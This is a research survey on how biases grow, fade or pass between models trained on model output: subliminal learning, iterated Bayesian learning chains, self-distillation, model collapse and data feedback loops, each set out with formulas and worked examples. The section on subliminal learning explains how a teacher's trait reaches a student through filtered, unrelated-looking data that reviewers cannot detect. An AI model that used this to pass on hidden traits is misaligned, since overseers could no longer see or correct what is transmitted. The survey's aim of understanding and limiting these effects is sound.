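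These experiments covered two-way image classification, so applying them to iterated amplification takes some extrapolation. But the loop does seem to favour easy cues, because X has to produce in one go what the overseer works out through subquestions. If the overseer is somewhat lenient towards a famous architect, the architect's name will be far easier for X to recognise than the quality of the drainage. X could then rely on the name more heavily than the overseer did, especially early in training or if X is small.

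Subramonian and colleagues instead define amplification using test error. They take the gap in error between two groups when one model learns both, and divide it by the gap when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 means amplification. They derived this ratio for linear models and found that it can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and no misleading feature links group and label. In one set of experiments, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, while models with fewer generally reduced it. With strong regularisation or short training, the ratio stayed near 1.

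This finding may not conflict with that of Hall and colleagues, who found amplification in small models, strongest early in training, because the two measures can disagree about the same model. If X underrates the maintenance costs of tram and bus designs by the same large amount, the gap between the groups is zero despite the bias. The measure used by Hall and colleagues is more relevant to iterated amplification because it compares X's answers directly with the training answers.

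### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, the bias is at least visible in the training examples. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
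2. The experimenters discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the prompt.
4. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the cat far more often than before.

The explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Let θ₀ be those weights, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that made it biased. Training on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by δ. In the derivation in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

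‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·Δ).

If δ·Δ is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. A simple case shows why it usually would be. Before training, the outputs of student and teacher on number sequences differ only because of εΔ. For a small ε this difference is about εJΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference gives δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, with η as the step size, and so

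δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖².

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the numbers. The argument holds even if the numbers have no connection with cats. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher for many unrelated reasons, so its training step need not line up with Δ.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared start matters, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For the students that beat every control, the last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the target animal.

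| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting point, but transfer is far stronger when they do. Experiments with larger models also found little or no transfer between model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student with a teacher from another family scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

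Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time under the system prompt used in training but only 13 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

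Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the LoRA explanation. They argue that the effect grows with any method that restricts how freely a model can fit its data, including LoRA. On 25,800 number sequences, a student whose weights were all trained named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter named it 87 per cent. Penalties on large weight changes and a larger number of distinct examples also strengthened transfer. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so the effect can't be purely a product of LoRA, though a developer can't count on transfer occurring at every setting.

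Iterated amplification may well meet the condition that teacher and learner share a starting point. In the 2018 system, a single X trained continuously, so the copies that helped H had almost the same weights as the learner. Restarting every round from a common base model would not necessarily help, because the copies and the new learner would still descend from the same weights. A quirk that X picked up in one round could then pass to its successor through answers that showed no sign of it to a reviewer. Switching to another model family in each round would probably reduce this transfer a good deal.

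Filtering the answers may not stop a teacher's bias from reaching the student. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that had the same overall frequencies, and students of three Pythia models still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer. When they repeated the test with a preference for elephants in four OLMo models, 5 to 36 per cent of the transfer remained. In iterated amplification, H or H' writes the final answer, which might disrupt these frequencies, but the experiments did not include that step.

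What a student acquires is also less clear than the cat example suggests. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour could make a student more likely to name related colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies use teachers that favour something, so they can't tell whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. If X acquires only the concept of maintenance, it may mention maintenance more often without inheriting the overseer's habit of underestimating its cost.

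## Why chains of learners drift to their own prior

A learner fills gaps in its training data according to its prior, so it ends up slightly different from its teacher. If it then teaches another learner of the same kind, that learner fills its gaps in the same way, and the small differences can add up. Linguists call this process iterated learning, and they study it because everyone learns language from people who also had to learn it.

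Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains in which every learner follows the rules of probability. They found that for one kind of learner, the chain in the long run reflects only the learners' prior, whatever the first teacher taught.

### The chain and the proof

Every learner starts with the same prior P(h), which gives a probability to each hypothesis h. The learner sees data d from its predecessor and applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior, its probability for each hypothesis in the light of the data:

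P(h | d) = P(d | h)·P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the probability that someone who holds h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples one hypothesis according to these posterior probabilities and produces new data from it. The next learner sees only those data.

Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. The prior need not be a conscious belief, and it can include limits on memory, experience from other tasks and the inductive bias of a learning algorithm, so the idea extends to neural networks.

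Each learner depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The hypotheses therefore form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. The probability that a learner picks i when its predecessor held j is

q(i | j) = Σ P(i | d)·P(d | j),

where the sum runs over all possible data d. These probabilities make up the chain's transition matrix. A distribution over hypotheses is stationary if one more learner leaves it unchanged.

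The proof that the prior is stationary is short. Suppose the current learner holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability P(j).

1. This learner produces data d with probability Σ P(d | j)·P(j), summed over j, which is P(d).
2. The next learner therefore picks i with probability Σ P(i | d)·P(d), summed over d.
3. By Bayes' rule, P(i | d)·P(d) equals P(d | i)·P(i). Summing P(d | i) over all possible data gives 1, which leaves P(i).

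The next learner thus holds each hypothesis with its prior probability too, so a chain at the prior stays there. To reach the prior from any starting point, a chain must also be able to get from every hypothesis to every other, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. The first condition fails if no two hypotheses could ever produce the same data, because each learner then copies its predecessor's hypothesis perfectly and the first teacher's hypothesis never changes. A little noise in the data removes this exception.

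A chain of learners works much like Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a complicated distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn given the current value of the other. In the chain, the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data. Known results about Gibbs sampling therefore carry over, including that the distance from the prior shrinks geometrically, by roughly the same factor with each learner.

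### Two hypotheses about trams

Suppose the learners must choose between hypothesis A, that trams cost less to maintain than buses, and hypothesis B, that they cost more. Their prior for A is 0.7. Each learner sees one report from its predecessor, and a report matches the predecessor's hypothesis 80 per cent of the time.

A report in favour of A raises the learner's probability for A from 0.7 to 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. A report in favour of B lowers it to 0.14/0.38, or 0.368. The transition probabilities follow:

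q(A | B) = 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 0.475

q(B | A) = 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.632 ≈ 0.204

In the long run, the share of learners who hold A is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.204), or 0.7, which is the prior. If a(t) is the probability that learner t holds A, then

a(t+1) = 0.475 + 0.321·a(t).

This has the same form as the simple model of compounding, b(t+1) = g·b(t) + c. The gain of 0.321 is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and it means that each learner brings the chain about two-thirds of the way to the prior. The starting point soon stops mattering:

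| | First teacher holds A | First teacher holds B |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 1 | 0 |
| Learner 1 | 0.796 | 0.475 |
| Learner 2 | 0.731 | 0.628 |
| Learner 3 | 0.710 | 0.677 |

Even if trams really cost more and the first teacher knows it, the third learner has a 0.68 probability of being wrong. The information is lost because each learner passes on only one noisy report, even though every learner reasons correctly. The chain keeps switching between A and B indefinitely, and spends about 70 per cent of its time on A.

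More data slows the drift but does not change its endpoint. The next table gives the calculated effect of showing each learner several independent reports.

| Reports per learner | Distance from the prior left after one round | Rounds needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | less than 1 |
| 5 | 79% | 3 |
| 10 | 95% | 12 |
| 20 | 99.5% | about 154 |

Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations with 260 artificial languages. Learners who saw more examples kept the same language for longer, but over a long run each language still appeared roughly in proportion to its prior probability.

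Distillation normally uses thousands of examples or more. If those examples clearly settle a question, the drift could take too many rounds to matter in practice. But a large training set can still contain very little evidence about a rare kind of question, and on such questions the learner is closer to the first row of the table.

### Learners that choose the likeliest hypothesis

A learner can also always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling from the posterior. The chain's long-run distribution then depends on more than the prior, and it can favor a hypothesis more or less strongly than the prior does.

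With a prior of 0.7 for A, a report in favour of B still makes B the likelier hypothesis, at 0.632, so the learner always adopts whichever hypothesis the report favours. The chain switches with probability 0.2 in both directions, and the share of A settles at 0.5, below its prior of 0.7. With a prior of 0.85, A remains likelier even after a report in favour of B, with a probability of 0.17/0.29, or 0.59. Every learner, from the first on, then picks A regardless of the report. The behaviour changes at a prior of 0.8, where a report in favour of B exactly offsets the prior.

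Uninformative data make exaggeration much easier. Suppose that half of the reports are about the cost of repainting, on which A and B agree. A learner who receives such a report falls back on the prior and picks A. The chain now settles at 0.86 for any prior between 0.5 and 0.8, because even a slight preference decides every case that the evidence leaves open. Picking the most likely label also exaggerates slight preferences, within a single round of distillation.

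Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, conclude that transmission from learner to learner can "magnify weak biases into strong linguistic universals". In a conference paper with the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths work through an example in which languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as types of verb ending. A language is fully regular if all four meanings belong to the same class. The learners have a weak preference for regularity and always choose the most likely language.

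Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, and together they had a prior probability of 2.3 per cent. Their share in the settled chain was far larger:

| Examples per learner | Share of fully regular languages |
|---|---|
| Prior alone | 2.3% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 84% |

The prior favoured any one regular language over any one completely irregular language by only 1.7 to 1. With ten examples per learner, the ratio rose to more than 4,000 to 1 once the chain had settled. Dowman and colleagues note that the strength of the prior often made no difference to the result, which depended on the order in which the prior ranked the languages. Giving learners fewer examples exaggerated the prior's preference further, whereas with learners who sample, the number of examples affects only how fast the chain settles.

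A strong bias at the end of a chain therefore doesn't show that the learners started with a strong one. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that the strengths of the two biases may even be unrelated. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017), a review that includes an experiment with adults, likewise finds no straightforward relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages.

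Neural networks don't clearly belong to either category. Griffiths and Kalish observe that training by gradient descent can amount to choosing the most likely hypothesis, since it produces a single set of weights. But how the model answers also matters. The convergence result for the data also holds for a learner that keeps all its hypotheses, weights them by posterior probability and samples data from the mixture. A calibrated model that samples its answers resembles this learner, while one that always outputs its most likely answer, or samples at a low temperature, is closer to the learners that exaggerate their prior. For iterated amplification, this suggests that how developers have X answer could affect whether a weak prior stays weak, though neither theoretical result covers such models exactly.

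### Chains of human learners

In a laboratory test of the theory, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette formed 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to predict the height of a vertical bar. After 50 trials with feedback on the correct height, the student made 50 predictions without feedback. The next student in the chain received those predictions as the correct answers. Nobody told the students that their responses would train someone else.

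Eight chains started from each of four rules. For the first student, the height either rose in a straight line with the width, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve or had no relation to the width. Earlier experiments had shown that people expect a rising straight line and learn it fastest, so the researchers knew roughly what prior to look for.

By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had converged on a rising straight line: all eight that started with one and 20 of the 24 that did not. Three chains ended with a falling line, including two that had started with one, and one chain had not settled. Even chains that began with random pairs of widths and heights usually produced a clear rising line within a few students.

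This is good evidence that a chain of people loses what its first member learned and moves towards what people expect anyway. It doesn't show which of the two theories fits better, because a strong prior with learners who sample would produce mostly rising lines, and so would a weaker prior with learners who choose the most likely rule. Nine students per chain were also too few to map the distribution that chains settle into.

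The theorem also assumes that all learners share one prior, which is unlikely to be true of people. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites work by Navarro and colleagues on chains that mix learners with different biases, in which the stronger biases tend to dominate. In the tram example, suppose each learner samples and is equally likely to have a prior of 0.5 or 0.95 for A. The average prior is 0.725, but the chain settles at 0.76 with one report per learner and at 0.79 with five. Learners with the stronger prior are more likely to disregard their predecessor, so they have more influence on the chain. Switching between model families from round to round should limit the transfer of hidden traits, but it would not necessarily produce an average of the families' biases.

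### Repeated distillation without Bayesian learners

A similar drift happens in ordinary curve fitting, even if the learner doesn't reason with probabilities. In self-distillation, a model trains on labelled data, a new model of the same design trains on the first model's predictions for the same inputs, and so on. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed this loop for models that fit a curve under a penalty on complexity, such as roughness. This penalty, called regularisation, acts as a prior. A common form of it is equivalent to choosing the most probable curve given the data, under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

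The analysis splits the labels into separate patterns, from broad trends that the penalty barely touches to fine wiggles that it suppresses. One round of training multiplies the size of each pattern by

s = d / (d + λ),

where d is larger for patterns that the model fits easily and λ is the strength of the penalty. Since s is below 1, every pattern shrinks in every round, and the fine ones shrink fastest. With λ = 1, a broad pattern with d = 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size per round and a fine one with d = 1 keeps 50 per cent. After five rounds they have kept 59 and 3 per cent.

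This calculation holds λ fixed. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix how closely each model must fit its labels, so λ varies from round to round. The labels keep shrinking until a flat line at zero fits them closely enough. The model then collapses to that line and stays there. In their example, the original labels were 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The first rounds improved the fit by smoothing out the noise, but later rounds flattened the wave, and the model collapsed after four fits.

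They also ran chains of more than ten rounds with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Test accuracy rose at first and then declined. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, as the theory predicts, although the theory strictly applies only to very wide networks.

The effect of this loop on an overseer's bias depends on the bias's shape. If the overseer misjudges a few scattered designs, the errors form a fine pattern and soon disappear. If the overseer underrates the costs of every tram design, the errors form a broad pattern and last much longer. If the overseer puts every cost 20 per cent too low, the bias has the same shape as the truth, so the two shrink together in the predictions. The loop also adds its own underestimate, which grows as the predictions sink towards zero.

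Original labels can stop the collapse. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, trained each new model on a weighted average of the original labels and the previous model's predictions. If the original labels have weight w and r(t) is the fraction of a pattern that remains after t rounds, then

r(t+1) = s·(1 − w)·r(t) + s·w.

The gain is now s·(1 − w), and the original labels add s·w in every round. The fraction settles at d/(d + λ/w), which is what a single round would give with a penalty of λ/w instead of λ. The table compares the two loops for λ = 1, with w = 1/4 in the last two columns.

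| Rounds | Broad pattern, predictions only | Fine pattern, predictions only | Broad pattern, with original labels | Fine pattern, with original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 74% | 21% |
| 20 | 12% | practically none | 69% | 20% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

So the prior still has more influence than in ordinary training, but it no longer erases everything.

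Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion: further rounds never have to hurt and can help a great deal. In their version, each model's target is

ξ × (previous model's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × (original label),

and they tune ξ separately for every round so that the final model is as accurate as possible. With ξ = 1 in every round, the loop is the one that collapses. With free tuning, an extra round can't raise the error, because setting ξ to zero in the first of them makes that round a repeat of the initial training. On real regression tasks, repeated self-distillation reduced the mean squared error by up to 47 per cent.

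For linear regression, they also proved that several rounds can reduce the error by a factor of up to r, where r is the number of independent directions in the input data. This requires special conditions, including that the true signal lies entirely along the strongest direction. The proof compares r rounds with ordinary training and with a single round of self-distillation. Its constants guarantee an advantage over the single round only if r is above about 500, although there could be an advantage at smaller r.

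The gains come mainly from removing random error. Pareek and colleagues assume the labels are correct on average, so their data contain no systematic bias. If the labels were biased, the loop would learn the bias, just as a single round of distillation does, and tuning ξ wouldn't reveal it unless the developers checked the model against answers without that bias. Overseers in iterated amplification may have no such answers.

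### When the overseer takes part in every round

The convergence theorem describes a chain with one initial teacher and no later ones. In iterated amplification, H or H' takes part in every round, so the overseer's bias re-enters each time. The theorem therefore doesn't apply unchanged, and the overseer's influence need not disappear as the first teacher's does.

A variation on the tram example illustrates the difference. Suppose that in one round out of ten, chosen at random, the reports come from an overseer who never changes hypothesis. In the other nine, they come from the previous learner. The learners sample, and their prior for A is still 0.7. The table gives the calculated share of learners who hold A in the long run.

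| Reports per round | No overseer | Overseer holds B | Overseer holds A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

With one report per round, the overseer hardly matters, because the chain returns to the learner's prior almost immediately. With 20 reports, each learner copies its teacher nearly perfectly. The chain would need about 154 rounds to move halfway back to the prior, but the overseer steps in every ten rounds on average and almost completely determines the result. If trams really cost more, the chain will usually be right when the overseer holds B and wrong when the overseer holds A. Better distillation protects the overseer's judgment, including any bias in it, from the learner's prior.

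Real iterated amplification lies somewhere between these cases. The overseer takes part in every round instead of one in ten, but part of each answer comes from X's subanswers, which carry X's prior. Where it falls between the two cases also depends on whether a human is still involved. In the 2018 system, the researchers kept collecting new decisions from H to update H'. If developers stopped collecting them and trained each new H' on the output of the previous one, H would become a first teacher like the one in the theorem. H's judgment, including any care H had taken over difficult cases, would then gradually give way to the prior of H'.

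The theorem also assumes that every learner starts from the same prior. The 2018 system instead trained one X continuously, so X entered each round with what it had learned before. In the long run, such a learner does not return to its prior. For example, a learner with a prior of 0.7 for A might see one report in favour of B, which lowers its probability for A to 0.37. It then trains only on reports that it generates from its own current beliefs. Its probability for A stays at 0.37 on average across runs, but each run drifts towards certainty. The learner ends up sure of A in 37 per cent of runs and sure of B in the other 63 per cent, and chance reports in the early rounds can decide which answer becomes permanent.

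Developers could measure how strongly the prior affects the model's answers by running some rounds without the overseer, using a fresh copy of the original model in each round. Psychologists have similarly proposed using chains of human learners to reveal biases that people can't or won't report. If the answers to a type of question changed quickly and in the same direction from several different starting points, the training examples would contain too little information about it to counteract the prior. This test would show which answers the model tends toward without the overseer, but it would not reveal a bias that the model and the overseer share.

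## What happens when models are trained for many rounds on model output

The theory of iterated learning describes idealised learners, but several research groups have studied actual language and image models, each trained on text or labels from an earlier one. Most of this work concerns model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy that can follow.

Repeatedly training models on model output can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Each model is trained on only a finite sample of its predecessor's output, so rare cases can disappear by chance. Each model may also shift the output in the same direction, so that a bias grows. Larger samples slow the loss of rare cases, but they don't stop a shared bias from growing.

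### How sampling removes rare cases

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss a chain of bell curves that shows the effect of sampling by itself:

1. Draw n numbers from a bell curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Draw n new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and discard the old ones.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The calculated variance is right on average, but it varies by chance, and these random factors multiply from round to round. If factors of 1.5 and 0.5 are equally likely, their average is 1, but one round of each leaves only 75 per cent of the original variance. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks towards zero in almost every chain. The table gives its typical size as a geometric mean.

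| Numbers per round | Variance left after 20 rounds | Variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 82% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% |

The mean also moves by a random step in each round. The steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, so the mean of a typical chain eventually settles. For large samples, about half of all chains settle within 0.8 standard deviations of the original mean. Chains are as likely to settle above the original mean as below it, so the process has no directional bias, although any single chain ends up with the wrong mean.

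Averages over many chains look more alarming because a few chains drift extremely far, which makes the expected squared distance from the original mean grow without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages are a poor guide for developers, who can run the process only once. *Context Collapse* (2026) also emphasizes results that describe almost every chain.

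Rare answers can disappear when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's answers about transit designs mentions an exception for historic buildings. If the next model is trained on a sample of 1,000 answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the exception. In that case the exception is lost unless the next model's prior supplies it.

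### What counts as model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues first treated model collapse formally in 2023, and their 2024 article in *Nature* brought it wide attention. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error on real text rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's error.

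Whether this was a collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions in use. Some require the error on real data to grow without limit, while others count any increase. Still others refer to vanishing variance, the disappearance of rare cases, or the appearance of output that the real data would never contain. Two research teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling within five rounds and then levelling off.

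Schaeffer and colleagues think many of the most dire predictions unrealistically assume that developers discard all earlier data in every round. They do consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. None of their eight definitions of model collapse is specific to a bias that grows in one direction, which a model could have while the variety of its outputs and its average accuracy stay about the same.

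Shumailov and colleagues traced collapse to three sources of error: finite samples, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfections in training. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises these sources. The last two can push every model in the same direction because they come from the model's design and the training method. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise lists the loss of diversity separately from the amplification of a model's biases and quirks.

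### How a bias grows without sampling error

Take again a kind of question that the first model answers with A 60 per cent of the time and with B otherwise, with nothing to separate the two cases. Each new model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly, from an unlimited number of examples. The only distortion comes from the sampling temperature T, which sharpens the odds in every round if it is below 1. The calculated share of A is as follows:

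| Rounds | T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% | 96% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |

With finite samples and T = 1, chance would eventually eliminate one of the answers. A would survive in 60 per cent of chains and B in 40 per cent, so A's average share across chains would not change. With T below 1, the loop favours A every time, and more data would make A's survival more certain.

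Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, also found in simulations that bias can grow without sampling error. They then trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own output and tested how it continued sentences on political topics. Its right-leaning bias increased over the generations. They tried three countermeasures (overfitting, preservation and accumulation), and the bias still grew when these reduced model collapse. Bias growth and model collapse also involved distinct sets of neurons, which suggests they have different causes.

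GPT-2 is a small, old model, and other models may not drift in the same direction. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), each generation started from one of four small pretrained models, and the share of politically neutral tweets rose.

A linear regression result shows how a loop can compound a bias even when the labels contain no noise. In *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024), each model has fewer examples than coefficients to learn, so it recovers only the part of the true pattern that its examples reveal and treats the rest as zero. Suppose each model has half as many examples as coefficients. If every model uses the same inputs, the squared error from the missing part stays at 50 per cent of the pattern's squared size, because later models lose nothing more. If each model draws fresh inputs, the error averages 50 per cent after one round, 75 after two and 88 after three. Iterated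 amplification would usually draw fresh questions in every round, so it could resemble the second case wherever a round contains too few examples to determine a pattern.

### The Bayesian account of amplification

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that language models which learn from their own output gradually amplify the bias in their prior. In their analysis, each learner sees m examples from its predecessor and picks the most probable hypothesis. If m is large enough for the examples to be representative, the learner's choice is equivalent to picking the hypothesis h that maximises

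log P₀(h) − m·D(h_old, h).

P₀(h) is the prior probability of h, and h_old is the predecessor's hypothesis. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly a typical example from h_old counts against h. It is zero if the two hypotheses produce the same data.

Ren and colleagues prove convergence by comparing the chain with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm, but the formula also allows a shorter argument. Keeping h_old incurs no penalty, because D is then zero. A learner therefore switches only to a hypothesis whose prior probability is higher by enough to outweigh the penalty, so the prior probability of the chosen hypothesis never falls. The chain stops when no available hypothesis meets this condition, ideally at a peak of the prior.

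This differs from the result that learners who sample their hypotheses converge to the prior. If the prior gives A 51 per cent and B 49 per cent, a chain of learners who sample spends 51 per cent of its time on A, while the chain that Ren and colleagues describe is supposed to end at A and stay there. In both cases the learner's prior determines the outcome, so the first teacher's bias fades if the prior opposes it and may seem to grow if the prior agrees with it.

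It is a strong assumption that the sample is representative. In the tram example, learners had a prior of 0.7 for A and always chose the most likely hypothesis. With one report each, they settled at a 50 per cent share of A. With 20 reports each, the calculated share is 82 per cent, which is above the prior but well below certainty because an unusual batch of reports can still switch the chain back to B. A very large m slows the chain instead, because the penalty then outweighs any difference in the prior.

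Ren and colleagues also assume that all learners share one prior and update it by Bayes' rule. If they add a check that rules out some hypotheses, the chain climbs to a peak among those that remain. They accept that practical training breaks some of these assumptions. The analysis doesn't strictly fit the weak-to-strong setting that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, where a stronger model trains on a weaker one's labels. It might still partly hold if the models learned from similar text and so have similar priors. The same reservation would apply to iterated amplification if developers moved to a larger model between rounds.

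### Testing the account in language models

In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues gave language models a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. A model read a few examples, wrote down a rule and generated new examples from it. The next copy of the model saw only those new examples. A rule could mark each object as on, off or undetermined, so there were 243 possible rules.

To create a known bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle, but it made rules that marked the screen as off more probable from the start. When the examples gave weak evidence, the probability of such rules approached 1 under five of six prompts, while stronger evidence limited the bias.

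In a second task, models invented acronyms. Common words made up 10 to 50 per cent of the first batch of 20, and 44 to 98 per cent after several rounds of imitation. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the final share was 22 to 50 per cent.

The models in both tasks learned from examples in their prompts, and their weights never changed. The copies in a chain therefore had the same prior, as the theory requires. Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B over many rounds on its own responses, and the responses became longer. But another model ranked the responses in each round, so they could have grown partly because that model ranked longer responses higher.

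Experiments that retrain the weights are more reassuring. Roe and colleagues found that planted traits mostly faded or held steady. When models trained on free-form documents, traits were amplified in only 12 of 270 runs. Where amplification occurred, small changes could remove it. One model that had learned from 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious over the cycles, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared. Some traits grew only as the text became incoherent, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

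The planted trait grew much more reliably with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. The two sets differed mainly in the planted trait, so every cycle pushed the weights further in the same direction. When Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original weights, the growth mostly vanished.

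The 2018 system also trained X continuously, but X learned by copying target answers, so training did not push it further toward a bias it already shared with the target. On this evidence, continuous training would be more dangerous if developers replaced imitation with training on preferences.

### When the bias rises and then levels off

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked gender bias in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it generated. They scored how differently it recognised the professions of men and women, with a higher score meaning a larger gap.

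The model either continued a real biography from its opening or wrote a new biography after reading three real ones. The researchers also compared training the same model further in each round with restarting each round from an earlier model.

| Round | Continued openings, continued training | New biographies, continued training | Continued openings, restarts | New biographies, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
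| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in the first round in all four versions, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' claim that the bias can worsen before other signs of collapse appear. The later rounds show no common trend. When the model continued real openings and was restarted each round, almost all of the increase came in the first round, which is what a gain well below 1 would produce.

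The gap in one version probably returned to 13.5 because the model had lost skill. Its MMLU score had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and it had also become worse at recognising professions. A model that guesses treats men and women alike, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

### A condition that keeps the bias bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found a condition under which a bias can't keep growing. In their loop, the training data grow in every round by m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the latest model. The condition is that training never adds much bias: for any set of labels on the same inputs, the model's bias must lie within a small distance δ of the bias in its training data. They call such training consistently calibrated. The model's bias then stays within

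((m + k)/m)·δ

of the bias in the human labels, however many rounds follow.

A simplified version shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each model trains only on the newest examples, and let b(t) be the excess of its bias over that of the human labels. The model's share of the labels is k/(m + k), so the next training set has an excess of k/(m + k) times b(t). Training then adds at most δ:

b(t+1) = (k/(m + k))·b(t) + δ.

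This is the simple model of compounding with g = k/(m + k) and c = δ, so the bias settles at c/(1 − g), the limit above. If models supply half of the new labels, the bias can reach twice δ. The limit is five times δ at 80 per cent and a hundred times δ at 99 per cent, and there is no limit without any new human labels.

The bound was useful when δ was small. Taori and Hashimoto trained classifiers on small AI-generated images, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

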